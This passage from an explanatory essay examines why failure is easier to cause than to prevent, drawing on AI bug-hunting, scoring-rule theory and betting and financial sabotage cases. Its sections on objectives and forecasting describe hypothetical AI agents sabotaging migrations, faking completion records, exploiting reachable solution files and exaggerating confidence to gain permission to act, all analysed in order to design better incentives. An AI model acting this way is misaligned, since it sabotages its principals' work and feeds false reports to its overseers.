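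The pattern holds only if defenders can eventually cover every point of attack and a fully covered point is safe. Missile defence probably fails the first condition. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying its missile, and every missile that gets through hits its target, 10 missiles against 10 interceptors produce two hits on average, and 100 against 100 produce 20. More interceptors per missile would help, but eventually they would get in each other's way. More spending by both sides therefore continues to favour the attacker.

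The software model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, although companies keep releasing new code. It also assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently, but if they use similar AI tools, they may find the same ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap would help defenders. In the model in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), offensive AI also makes defensive AI less effective, and this effect grows with the amount of defensive AI in use. Heavy spending on both sides may therefore favour defence less than the simpler model suggests.

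### How AI has changed the search for bugs

Since early 2026, AI has made security flaws so much easier to find that some defenders think they can reach the point where the advantage shifts to them. Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 security flaws in a single release of its Firefox browser. According to Anthropic, that was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found two releases earlier with an older Claude model.

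Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, makes an argument close to Garfinkel and Dafoe's in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026). (A *zero-day* is a flaw unknown to the software's makers.) When people can find bugs that machines can't, an attacker can spend months of skilled work looking for just one. The attacker loses that advantage if machines can find them all easily. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Holley calls the defects "finite", and that Mozilla had not seen Mythos find any that an elite human researcher could not have found. Anderson's calculation depended on there being too many bugs to find, so it no longer applies to browsers if Holley is right about them.

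But finding a flaw doesn't make anyone safer until somebody fixes it. Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly the first month of their project. Anthropic also scanned open-source software, which anyone may inspect and which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May 2026 it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. A dashboard quoted by Openwall (2026), a computer security project, listed 97 fixes for 1,596 reported flaws of any severity. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, much as Anderson had imagined Microsoft ignoring the official's reports.

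The low numbers partly reflect timing. Maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and many had received their reports only recently. Anthropic also says it probably missed some fixes that maintainers made without announcing them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls the data "fishy" and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic had already explained in its May update that publishing full details before the fixes were widely installed would put users at risk.

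Companies that control their own code have fixed flaws faster. In three weeks, business customers used another Claude model to fix more than 2,100. The difficulty of defence therefore depends a good deal on who has to make the repair. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that customers of large technology firms benefit from those firms' spending on security, but many also run their own software, which needs separate investment. Firefox may get close to having no findable bugs while a small company's booking system still has many that are easy to find.

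Attackers have the new tools too. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first attacker it had identified using a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. The attacker had planned to use this one widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that by discovering the exploit first. In November, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reported that Google had found an AI system designed to study published fixes and write exploits for the flaws they repair. A published fix therefore gives attackers a clue about how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it.

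Counts of actual attacks don't yet show whether attackers or defenders have gained more. Google identified 100 zero-days that attackers used in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (Paganini, 2026, *Google GTIG*). Those figures show no steady trend, include only detected attacks, and end before the large AI searches of 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

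How quickly defenders can repair flaws now seems to matter most. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) reaches a similar result in a mathematical model. When the cost of attacking was very low, the defender did best by putting all extra spending into responding faster rather than finding more flaws. Compared with a defender who could invest only in finding flaws, this cut the expected time under an attacker's control from 0.79 to 0.30 in the model's units, and lowered the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10.

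### "At least once" and "never"

The wording of a target can create the same asymmetry as a series or parallel system. A single event is enough to make the claim "this will happen at least once" true, or the claim "this will never happen" false. The opposite result requires preventing the event every time, which is usually harder than causing it once.

The event need not be harmful, as these targets for a software company show.

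| Target | Cheap direction | Result of causing the event |
|---|---|---|
| At least one customer record leaks this week | Make it true | Harmful |
| At least one engineer tests the backup this week | Make it true | Useful |
| No customer loses access this week | Make it false | Harmful |
| Nobody repairs the broken login page this week | Make it false | Useful |

An agent that bet against the last target would have a reason to repair the login page. Anyone writing an objective should therefore ask which event is easy to cause and whether they would want it to happen, because asking only whether the target describes a success or a failure can give the wrong answer.

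Causing a failure also gets easier when there are more opportunities for one. If a service has an independent 10% chance of going down on any day, the chance of at least one outage in a week is 52%. A longer period also gives an agent that wants an outage more chances to cause one, while an agent trying to prevent outages has to guard the service for more days. Match-fixing exploits the same advantage in betting markets, since it often involves a small event that one player can cause alone.

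The wording of an objective doesn't alone determine how hard it is to meet. "At least one person walks on Mars by 2030" needs only one success, but that would take enormous resources. An objective that something "never" happens can also be easy to meet if the agent can stop the activity altogether, as when the agent in the earlier example prevented lost records by preventing the migration.

Many targets combine the two forms. "The migration is finished by Friday" can mean that at some moment before the deadline, all 100 jobs are complete. The engineers need that to happen only once, so a saboteur can choose any job but has to keep at least one unfinished until the deadline. If the engineers check for locks every hour, the saboteur may have to lock tables repeatedly, and the cost of failure could rise well above 2. If a script checks the jobs only at five o'clock on Friday, one lock at 4:55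 is enough to make the migration miss its target.

### What carries over to objectives

Whoever writes an objective is in much the same position as Anderson's official, because they have to close every loophole and the agent needs only one left open. Suppose an objective has 100 possible loopholes and the writer closes each independently with 99% probability. The chance that at least one stays open is 63%, the same as the chance that at least one of the 100 conversion jobs fails.

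The author may be even worse off than the official, who had far more testing time than the attacker. During training, an agent may attempt a task millions of times, while the author looks at only a few of them.

Anderson's remedies also apply here. Just as a new compiler could remove a whole class of bugs, moving the migration's status record to a machine the agent can't reach would rule out every hack that involves editing it. A short, simple check is easier to inspect completely than a long one, in the same way that a small security core is easier to test. Whoever writes the check also has to decide what it reports when it crashes, since a crash may be the easiest result to cause.

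Making a loophole harder to exploit can help even if it stays open. Anderson's attacker is determined to break in, but an agent may not use a loophole that takes more effort than honest work. In the experiment by Roth and colleagues, two models stopped cheating once they had to search for the solution file, even though the file was still there. A stronger agent might have found it, so hiding a loophole gives less lasting protection than removing it.

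The biggest difference is that whoever writes an agent's objective sets the payoffs. An army can't decide how much a stolen list of informers is worth to its enemies, but a company can decide how much reward its agent gets for a failed migration. In Varian's model, the attacker gives up when an attack costs too much relative to what a failure is worth. If the agent gains nothing from a failure, the company doesn't have to protect every table from the agent.

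Removing the reward for failure doesn't work against faked success, because the company can't stop rewarding "finished" without also removing the reward for real work. To prevent faking, the company has to make a false "finished" harder to produce than a true one.

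## Forecasters who can change what they forecast

The agent in the migration example received a fixed reward for a correct prediction. Forecasting systems more often have the agent give a probability and reward accuracy with a proper scoring rule. Such a rule rewards honest forecasts, but an agent can still lock the table to make the migration fail and then honestly forecast failure.

The quadratic rule is a common example. Let x be 1 if the migration finishes by Friday and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that forecasts success with probability r receives

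score = 1 − (x − r)²

If the true chance of success is p, the average score is

1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r²

The slope of this expression in r is 2(p − r), so the average score rises until r reaches p and falls after that. The honest forecast is therefore the best one, and it earns

G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p)

At p = 0.7 the expected score is 0.79. It rises to 1 when either success or failure is certain, so an agent gains the same 0.21 by forcing either outcome and prefers whichever costs less to force. Accuracy pay is therefore an either-side objective, even though the agent never has to name a side. Suppose the company pays 100 points per unit of score, and forcing success and failure still cost 40 and 2 points. The agent then earns an average of 79 points by doing nothing, 60 by forcing success and 98 by forcing failure.

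In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) derive the same p(1 − p) as an honest forecaster's average penalty and point out that people who want a low average should avoid uncertain questions. Someone whose average is 0.09 should skip every question with a probability between 10% and 90%, even when they know the probability exactly. People on a forecasting website can only look for easy questions, but an agent with access to the database can make a hard question easy.

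A weak agent tends to reinforce the more likely result, as it did under the flat payment. Hindering is again worthwhile only if the agent can push the chance of success below 0.3.

Switching to another standard scoring rule doesn't solve the problem. For any fixed forecast, the agent's average score is a straight-line function of the event's true probability. An honest agent gets the score on the highest of these lines at each probability. The upper edge of a set of straight lines curves upwards, so the agent scores best when the probability is 0 or 1. The logarithmic rule, which developers use in another form to train language models, has this shape too. The standard rules give the same score at both ends, but a principal can make the scores differ.

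### A bonus for the good outcome

Suppose the company adds a bonus b whenever the migration succeeds. The agent receives it whatever it forecast, so the honest forecast is still the best one. The average pay becomes

1 − p(1 − p) + bp

If the agent lowers the chance of success from p to a smaller p′, its average pay changes by

(p − p′)(1 − b − p − p′)

This is positive only if p + p′ is less than 1 − b. If b is at least 1, the forecaster never gains by lowering the chance, even if doing so takes no effort.

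| Plan | Accuracy pay only | With a bonus of 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, forecast 70% | 79 | 149 |
| Force success, forecast 100% | 60 | 160 |
| Force failure, forecast 0% | 98 | 98 |

With the full bonus, the agent repairs the conversion jobs. A smaller bonus may be enough while the migration is likely to succeed. For example, with a bonus of 30 points, doing nothing earns 100 and sabotage earns 98. But if the migration's chance of success drops to 40%, doing nothing earns only 88, and the agent has a reason to sabotage it. To prevent this at every starting chance of success, the bonus must be as large as the full range of the accuracy score. The bonus addresses only sabotage, and it also increases the reward for writing a false "finished" into the status record.

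Shi and colleagues (full paper in *Internet and Network Economics*, 2009) study such rules in general. They call a scoring rule *principal-aligned* if a change that makes the principal worse off on average never raises the forecaster's best average pay. They prove that a rule has this property only if the best average pay can be written as g(V), where V is the principal's expected benefit and g is a convex function that never decreases. If the company values a finished migration at 1 and an unfinished one at 0, V equals p. The quadratic rule with a bonus of 1 gives 1 + p², which fits the definition.

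With more than two outcomes, the company has to give up some information to keep the agent aligned. Suppose a migration is worth 1 to the company if it finishes on Friday, 0.5 if it finishes over the weekend and 0 if it fails. A certain weekend finish and a coin toss between Friday and failure both have an expected benefit of 0.5. If the agent could earn more from one than from the other, it would also gain by switching to a version of the more rewarding option that was slightly worse for the company. An aligned rule therefore has to reward both equally, so the agent has no reason to tell the company which it expects.

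Shi and colleagues find that more scoring rules can be aligned when the principal is unsure of its own values and wants to deter only actions that would be bad under all of them. If the changes those actions would cause all point in broadly the same direction, fixed bonuses for particular outcomes can align any scoring rule with bounded payments. Their model leaves out the agent's effort, so it can't predict whether an agent will help. It shows only that the payment gives the agent no reason to do something worse than it would have done anyway. They also assume that the forecast has no other consequences for the forecaster, such as a manager's anger when a product misses the predicted release date.

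### Paying several forecasters

A company may want forecasts from ten agents instead of one. It can get them cheaply with a market scoring rule, which pays each forecaster their own score minus the previous forecaster's. Most of the payments cancel out, so under the quadratic rule, if the first agent starts from an official forecast of 50%, the company pays at most 0.25 in total, however many agents take part.

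The bonus cancels out too, because it appears in both scores. Suppose the first agent forecasts 70%. If the second agent then forecasts the true chance p, it earns an average of

(p − 0.7)²

This is 0.09 if success is certain and 0.49 if failure is certain. The second agent gains over five times as much by wrecking the migration as by securing it, even before counting how little effort the lock takes. To remove that incentive, the company would have to give the second agent a separate bonus of at least 1.4, and later agents would need their own bonuses.

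Shi and colleagues prove that this expense is unavoidable. They assume that no forecaster should expect to lose by taking part, and that a careful forecast must be able to earn at least c more than a fixed, thoughtless one guarantees. In an aligned scheme, a forecaster's best pay never falls as the principal's prospects improve, so every forecaster must earn at least c when the best outcome is certain. With n forecasters, the principal must be ready to pay cn, whereas a market scoring rule can require only c. If c is 100 points, ten forecasters may cost 1,000 points instead of 100, and the principal pays the most when everybody agrees that all will go well.

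This makes an open aligned market impractical, because people could join just to collect the subsidy. Shi and colleagues think an in-house market may still be affordable, since a company has a limited number of employees. The number of AI agents is less naturally limited if anyone in the company can start another copy.

An unaligned market is cheaper, but its participants may coordinate on an outcome. In the game described earlier, where Alice and Bob trade and then vote on the result, Bob sometimes doesn't trade. Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, calculate how often he must stay out for Alice's price to reflect her real estimate. In one case under the quadratic rule, he must stay out more than about 95% of the time.

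### When the forecast itself changes the event

An agent may also influence the migration through its forecast alone, without touching the database. If it forecasts failure, the head of engineering may move staff to a more promising project, which makes the migration more likely to fail. Researchers call such forecasts *performative*. A forecast of 20% takes no more effort than one of 80%, so effort no longer determines which outcome the agent pushes toward.

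Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models this as a drift towards the forecast. If the original chance is p and the agent forecasts r, the new chance is

αr + (1 − α)p

where α is the weight of the forecast. The table shows what an agent would forecast under the quadratic rule to earn the highest average score.

| Original chance of success | Weight of the forecast | Best-scoring forecast | New chance of success |
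|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.25 | 80% | 72.5% |
| 70% | 0.5 | 100% | 85% |
| 30% | 0.25 | 20% | 27.5% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0% | 15% |

The agent exaggerates whatever was already likely, which helps good projects and hurts struggling ones. Its forecasts are also wrong, even after accounting for their effect on the outcome.

Chan adds audits that may catch a misreport and impose a penalty. The expected penalty is (k/2)(r − p)², where k measures how severe the audits are. As long as k is greater than 4α − 2, the best forecast under the quadratic rule is

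r = p + α(2p − 1) / (k + 2 − 4α)

or the nearest possible probability if this falls outside the range from 0 to 1. With p = 0.7 and α = 0.25, the forecast falls from 80% without audits to 75% when k is 1 and 71% when k is 9. It never quite reaches 70%, because the expected penalty for a very small lie is tiny compared with the gain. Chan proves that no strictly proper rule makes the honest forecast optimal in this model, however large the penalty, unless the event is certain, impossible or exactly even.

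A forecast can also make the outcome it predicts less likely. If a candidate seems sure to win, supporters may stay at home and make the race closer. In Chan's model of this case, the agent understates its confidence to keep the event predictable. Chan's remedy for both cases is to pay a flat fee and rely on the audit alone, so the agent has nothing to gain from a more predictable event. But an auditor has to recognise a misreport, and an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as an accurate one. Chan also says it is unclear how to impose the penalty on an algorithm.

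Oesterheld and colleagues allow the forecast to affect the event in any way. They look for a *fixed point*, a forecast that is still accurate after everybody has reacted to it. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate.

Under the quadratic rule, accurate forecasts of 10% and 90% both score 0.91 on average, so the AI has no incentive to prefer a probable escape to a probable run. It can score higher with an inaccurate forecast. A forecast of 100% makes a run 94.6% likely and scores 0.946. The best calming forecast is about 3%, which leaves an 8% chance of a run and scores 0.92. An AI that maximises its score would therefore announce that a run is certain. If it also received a bonus of 1 whenever there was no run, the alarming forecast would score 1.00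 and the calming one about 1.84. The AI would then prefer to calm readers, although its forecast still wouldn't be exact.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it is at the edge of the possible range. With two outcomes, if the true chance moves half as far as the forecast does, the best-scoring forecast under the quadratic rule can miss by up to 25 percentage points. With five outcomes and randomly generated reactions, the average distance between the forecast and the true distribution was 0.100, which is about the distance produced by moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. A quarter of the distances were larger than 0.138.

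When there are only two outcomes, a principal who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can design a scoring rule that makes the error as small as it likes. But such a rule makes the rewards for accuracy extremely uneven. A human expert might stand to gain millions of dollars from accuracy when the probability is near two thirds and only a few cents when it is near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every rule achieving such small errors has this defect. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the forecast's influence while that influence is small.

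Another approach is to train the model as if its forecasts did not affect outcomes, so that each update only makes the forecast fit what happened. Under suitable conditions this leads to a fixed point, but which one may depend on where training started. Hudson lists ways a model could still come to exploit its influence. For instance, it might search for high-scoring forecasts, or developers might keep whichever models score best.

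Accuracy may not be what the principal needs most, either. In an example from Sempere and Lawsen, different forecasts about Ebola provoke different responses, and the forecast that leads to the fewest deaths may not be the most accurate.

### Forecasts that guide decisions

Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can be accurate, because any forecast above 70% triggers extra care, which lowers the risk to 20%, and any forecast of 70% or below leaves the risk at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, the highest that doesn't trigger extra care. Its expected score under the quadratic rule is 0.87, compared with about 0.59 for a forecast just above the threshold.

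The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, and choose the option with the lower risk. But it can check only the forecast for the option it chooses. If the forecaster is honest, the patient receives care and the forecaster scores 0.84. If the forecaster falsely claims that care would raise the risk above 90%, the hospital withholds care and never tests that claim. The honest forecast of 90% without care then scores 0.91, because death is easier to predict in this case.

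Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. If a principal always takes the action that looks best, no *symmetric* scoring rule (one that treats all outcomes alike) can ensure that a single forecaster leads the principal to the best action. The principal can avoid this by choosing actions at random, so that it might test any forecast, but the hospital would then sometimes have to withhold care it believed would save a life.

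The principal can also give up symmetry and pay for good outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, ask which payments lead an expert to reveal both the best action and an honest forecast for it. According to Hudson, their work shows that a principal can get the best action by letting the expert choose it and paying in proportion to the benefit. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) adds to such a reward an accuracy payment, which must be smaller than the difference in expected benefit between any two actions. In the hospital example, if survival is worth 1, the options differ by 0.7, so an accuracy payment between 0 and 0.7 could never make up for the reward the expert would lose by steering the hospital away from care.

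These solutions require the principal to put a value on outcomes, which can be very difficult. The forecaster may also have its own reasons to want a particular decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes a payment that offsets the forecaster's private interest, so that the payment and the interest together act like a proper scoring rule. To set this payment, the principal needs to know what each decision is worth to the forecaster.

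Such an interest can arise from the oversight of AI itself. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) considers a model that reports its confidence, is rewarded for accuracy, and may act only if the report is high enough. Suppose the bar is 90%, and permission to act is worth 0.04 on the scale of the quadratic score. If the model's actual estimate of success is 80%, reporting 90% lowers its expected score by only 0.01, so it exaggerates. It would do the same for any estimate between 70% and 90%, because exaggerating by 20 points lowers the expected score by exactly 0.04. The principal can predict this distortion and allow for it. A bar of 90% works well for a principal who wants to approve every model with a true chance above 70%, although the reports near the bar are misleading.

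### Paying forecasters to beat each other

Hudson's remedy is to keep the scoring symmetric and add a second forecaster. Each forecaster's reward is its own accuracy score minus the other's, or minus the average of the others' scores if there are more than two forecasters. Steering the hospital towards a more predictable option raises every forecaster's accuracy score, so none of them gains by doing it.

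If both forecasters claim that extra care leads to a 95% risk of death, the hospital withholds care, their scores are equal and both earn zero. One of them can do better by honestly forecasting 20%. If the hospital believes the more favourable forecast for each option, it then provides the care. The honest forecaster scores an average of 0.84 and the other about 0.28, so the honest one gains 0.56 and the other loses the same amount. Exaggerating the benefits of a bad option also fails, because the hospital would choose that option and an honest rival would score higher.

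Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report, the principal takes its preferred action and receives honest forecasts for it. Forecasters can't gain by lying about the other options, though lying about them may not lower their scores either. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only this kind of zero-sum scoring can work whatever the principal's preferences are, so developers are unlikely to get the right incentives by accident.

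The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities and that each is willing to exploit another's lie. If two forecasters keep reporting the same false probabilities, both earn zero, as they would by telling the truth, so the scheme doesn't reward honesty until one of them changes its report.

Hudson tested the idea with small neural networks in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately let the networks benefit from influencing the principal's choice. With ordinary accuracy training, forecasts for the chosen actions became very accurate, but average accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the principal's benefit stopped growing. With zero-sum training, average accuracy and the principal's benefit both kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it. One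 version, which compared two slightly different forecasts from the same network, worked faster than removing the reward for influence. These results are encouraging, but the networks only made forecasts, and Hudson notes that the method still needs testing in more complex settings with real data.

An agent that can secretly act on the event breaks the assumption of shared knowledge. Suppose two agents forecast whether the migration will succeed. One honestly says 70%, while the other secretly locks the table so that the migration fails, and forecasts 0%. The saboteur scores 1 and its rival scores 0.51, so it gains 0.49. If it had secretly guaranteed success instead, it would have gained only 0.09, because the rival already thought success was likely. Zero-sum scoring removes the reward for steering the principal towards a predictable action, but it rewards a saboteur for knowing about a failure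 that its rival could not foresee.

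## What betting and financial sabotage show

Gamblers who pay an athlete to play badly are in much the same position as the forecaster who secretly locks the table. The people in court cases about such schemes could bet on either side of an event and also influence the result, so the cases help test whether manipulators choose the side that is easier to cause.

### Leaving a game early

A sportsbook, a company that takes bets on sport, might let customers bet on whether a basketball player will finish a game with over or under 5.5 rebounds. Gamblers call a bet on one player's performance a *prop bet*. A player who wants the over to win has to collect at least six rebounds while the other team tries to prevent it, but one who wants the under to win only has to leave the game before reaching six. The player's total can't change after leaving.

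Jontay Porter, then a forward for the Toronto Raptors, told gamblers that he would leave the games of 26 January and 20 March 2024 early because of supposed injuries, according to *Current and Former National Basketball Association Players and Four Other Individuals*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York. He played less than five minutes in each game, and the gamblers won many of their bets that his statistics would fall below set totals. Porter admitted the scheme in July 2024 and told the judge that he had wanted "to get out from under gambling debt", as Field Level Media's *Jontay Porter pleads guilty in gambling scandal* (2024) reported. Prosecutors recommended 41 to 51 months in prison, and the National Basketball Association (NBA) banned him for life.

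The Bakersfield Californian (2024) reported that, in a complaint, prosecutors accused one of the gamblers of pressing an unnamed player to pay off such debts by leaving games early to fix bets, an arrangement the two called a "special". The player needed no money or skill to leave early.

Prosecutors allege that Terry Rozier, a much better-known player, did the same while playing for the Charlotte Hornets on 23 March 2023. Rozier denies it and faces trial in February 2027. According to the original charges, he told a longtime friend, Deniro Laster, that he would leave the game with an injury, and Laster and others bet more than $200,000 that his statistics would fall below the sportsbooks' lines. Rozier left after nine minutes. Prosecutors later put the bets at more than $250,000 and accused him of taking a bribe (Boone, 2026, *Former Miami Heat guard Terry Rozier indicted on new bribery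 charges*).

Prosecutors say the plan partly failed. The bets on few rebounds lost because Rozier already had four, more than his line, when he left. He and the gamblers then allegedly cut the bribe from $100,000 to about $70,000. Leaving early guarantees that an under bet wins only if the player has not already passed the line.

At least three of Rozier's co-defendants have pleaded guilty. Damon Jones, a former player whom prosecutors accused of selling inside information about other games, pleaded guilty in April 2026, as Boone reported. In May the gambler Marves Fairley admitted paying Rozier's friend $100,000 for the tip, and in December Laster admitted wire fraud conspiracy, according to Tupikova (2026), in *Deniro Laster Pleads Guilty in Rozier NBA Betting Case*. The government's original theory was that Rozier kept sportsbooks from making informed decisions about bets. His lawyers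 argue that this theory conflicts with a Supreme Court ruling that narrowed the wire fraud law.

Before the 2024–25 season, the NBA's betting partners agreed to stop offering unders (bets that a player's statistics will fall below a set number) on players with two-way or 10-day contracts. A two-way player, as Porter was, splits the season between an NBA team and a minor-league team. Players on these contracts earn the least and have the least secure jobs, so they have less to lose than a star if they are caught. Customers can still bet that these players will do well, but can no longer bet that they will do badly, which a player can bring about by leaving the game early.

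The rule wouldn't have covered Rozier, who had a four-year contract worth more than $90 million. If the charges against him are true, a large salary doesn't reliably deter sabotage.

### A single pitch

Sportsbooks let customers bet during a baseball game on whether a pitch would be a ball or a strike and on how fast it would travel, so a pitcher could decide these bets with one throw. A pitch is a ball if it misses the strike zone and the batter doesn't swing. Even excellent pitchers sometimes miss the zone by accident, so nobody can guarantee a strike, but missing on purpose is much easier. A pitcher can also throw more slowly than usual, but he can't throw faster than his physical limit.

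In November 2025 the same federal prosecutors charged two Cleveland Guardians pitchers, Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz, with rigging such bets (*Two Current Major League Baseball Players Charged in Sports Betting*, 2025). By the prosecutors' account, Clase told gamblers in advance the speed and type of certain pitches, and threw many of them into the dirt to make sure the umpire called a ball. Gamblers won at least $400,000 on Clase's pitches and $60,000 on two of Ortiz's. Prosecutors said the gamblers agreed to pay each pitcher $5,000 for the first of those two pitches and $7,000 for the second.

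On 7 December 2026 a Brooklyn jury found Clase guilty of four conspiracy charges, according to El Nuevo Día's *Declaran culpables a Emmanuel Clase y Luis Ortiz en caso de apuestas* (2026). The jury convicted Ortiz of conspiring to launder money but acquitted him of three other conspiracy charges. The verdict supports the prosecutors' account of Clase much more strongly than their account of Ortiz.

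The trial focused on 20 pitches, 18 of them by Clase, according to News 12 Westchester's *Cleveland Guardians pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz convicted in gambling conspiracy* (2026). If those pitches account for all the winnings, each one earned the gamblers about $23,000 on average. A single ball does the team little harm, because the pitcher can still get the batter out with the next few throws. It also attracts little attention, since every pitcher throws balls. The method could still fail. According to the indictment, a Los Angeles Dodgers batter swung at one of Clase's bad pitches in May 2025, which made it a strike, and the gamblers lost.

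Clase had a $20 million, five-year contract, so he too had a lot to lose. He may have thought he was very unlikely to get caught, in which case even a very large loss would have done little to deter him.

The day after prosecutors announced the charges, Major League Baseball said that sportsbooks with more than 98% of the US market would limit bets on individual pitches to $200. Blum (2025), in *MLB, sports betting operators cap bets on individual pitches*, reports that the sportsbooks also agreed to exclude these bets from *parlays*. A parlay combines several predictions into one bet, which pays much more than separate bets but only if every prediction comes true. Without the ban on parlays, gamblers could have got around much of the cap. At even odds, a $200 parlay on five rigged pitches would win $6,200, while five separate $200 bets would win $1,000 in total.

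The cap still allows bets on both sides but reduces what a manipulator can earn from either. If the gamblers pay two bribes of $5,000, they need 50 winning bets of $200 at even odds to recover the money. That is possible, since prosecutors said this group placed hundreds of bets, but it takes many accounts and is easier for the sportsbooks to notice.

### Shares and loans

Stock markets have let people profit from failure for much longer. A *put option* gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share price falls. Someone could therefore try to profit by buying put options on a company and then damaging it. In his 2006 chapter on foul play, Robin Hanson surveyed the evidence for such attacks and found no profitable sabotage.

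Roger Duronio, a systems administrator at the brokerage UBS PaineWebber, tried and failed to profit from sabotaging its computers. Before resigning in 2002, angry about his bonus, he planted a *logic bomb*, code that waits for a set time and then does damage. He also spent more than $20,000 on put options, betting that shares in the parent bank, UBS, would fall. The code deleted files on more than 1,000 computers, and repairs cost the company about $3 million, but the shares didn't fall as he had hoped. A court later sentenced him to about eight years in prison.

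Deleting the files was easy for someone with an administrator's access. But the options paid off if the share price fell, and the value of a global bank depends on far more than the computers at its American brokerage. In the terms used earlier, the share price, unlike the computers, had no weakest link. An agent that can easily break something gains from doing so only if its target depends on that thing.

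In April 2017, eleven years after Hanson's survey, a man in Germany set off three bombs beside the bus taking the football team Borussia Dortmund to a match, injuring a player and a police officer. He had bought put options on the club's shares and hoped to profit when their price fell. In 2018 a court convicted him of attempted murder and sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

A football club is easier to harm than a bank, because much of its value lies in a few players who may travel on the same bus. The club's shares still didn't collapse after the attack, which fits Hanson's explanation that a company's value is hard to influence. But the attack shows that some people will do terrible things for this kind of reward, so Hanson's result doesn't mean that nobody would try.

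Financial manipulation has worked better when a contract depended on a narrow event. A *credit default swap* pays its buyer if a named borrower fails to meet its debts. Unlike most insurance, it doesn't require the buyer to own what it covers, in this case the borrower's debt. In 2013 GSO, a part of the investment firm Blackstone, held swaps on the Spanish gambling company Codere. GSO offered Codere a loan, and Codere agreed to pay interest a couple of days late. The delay counted as a default, and GSO reportedly earned about $15 million from its swaps.

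GSO made a similar arrangement with the American homebuilder Hovnanian in 2018. It offered cheap loans, and Hovnanian skipped an interest payment of about $1 million it owed to its own subsidiary. A hedge fund that had sold swaps on Hovnanian sued. The parties settled, and Hovnanian made the payment before the grace period ended, so the swaps did not pay out.

Nobody had to ruin either company, and both stood to get money they needed. A missed payment was supposed to be a sign that a borrower couldn't pay, but GSO used its loans to bring about missed payments by borrowers that could, faking failure much as others fake success. In 2019 the swaps industry introduced a contract change under which a missed payment doesn't count as a default if it neither results from nor causes a decline in the borrower's finances.

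People who sell these swaps have the opposite incentive, because they don't have to pay out if the borrower survives. In 2014, some sellers of swaps on the failing retailer RadioShack reportedly helped to finance it, and the company stayed out of bankruptcy for a few more months, until many of the contracts had expired. But keeping a failing chain open takes a great deal of money, while a healthy company can miss a payment by waiting two days.

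### Fires, words and attendance

Prediction markets offer bets on many events that are narrower than a company's value. During the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, Polymarket users could bet on how many acres the Palisades fire would burn. One person can start a fire with a match, but containing it may take thousands of firefighters, so the harmful outcome is easier to cause.

The incentive for arson depends on how such a contract is worded. A bet on the Palisades fire alone gives an arsonist little reason to start a separate fire several miles away, because those acres wouldn't count unless the fires merged. A bet on the total area burned in California would count them. Wind and dry vegetation mainly determine whether large fires grow or stop, and a new fire might add too little to decide the bet.

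By contrast, staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US prediction markets, presume that bets on what a person will say are open to manipulation (Tupikova, *CFTC Staff Say Mention Markets Are Presumptively Open to Manipulation*, 2026). On 22 September 2026 they issued an advisory on what traders call "mention markets", which also include bets on whether a person will attend an event or interact with another person (Newsroom America, *CFTC Issues Staff Advisory on "Mention Market" Event Contracts*, 2026). The staff want exchanges to make a stronger case before listing such contracts (Tupikova, 2026).

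A speaker needs to say a word only once to make it come up, as the cryptocurrency executive did when reading out the whole list, but keeping it out means avoiding it throughout the speech and in every answer. If nobody expects the word, a bet that it will be said is also cheap, and saying it barely harms the speech. These markets fit the claim that people with influence over a target tend to push it in the easier direction, though they would refute a claim that manipulators always make things fail.

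The outcome that is easier to cause is not the same for all three kinds of bet in the advisory. A person who has bet on attending an event has to travel there and get in, while a person who has bet against attending can stay at home. A meeting takes two people, and either can prevent it by refusing.

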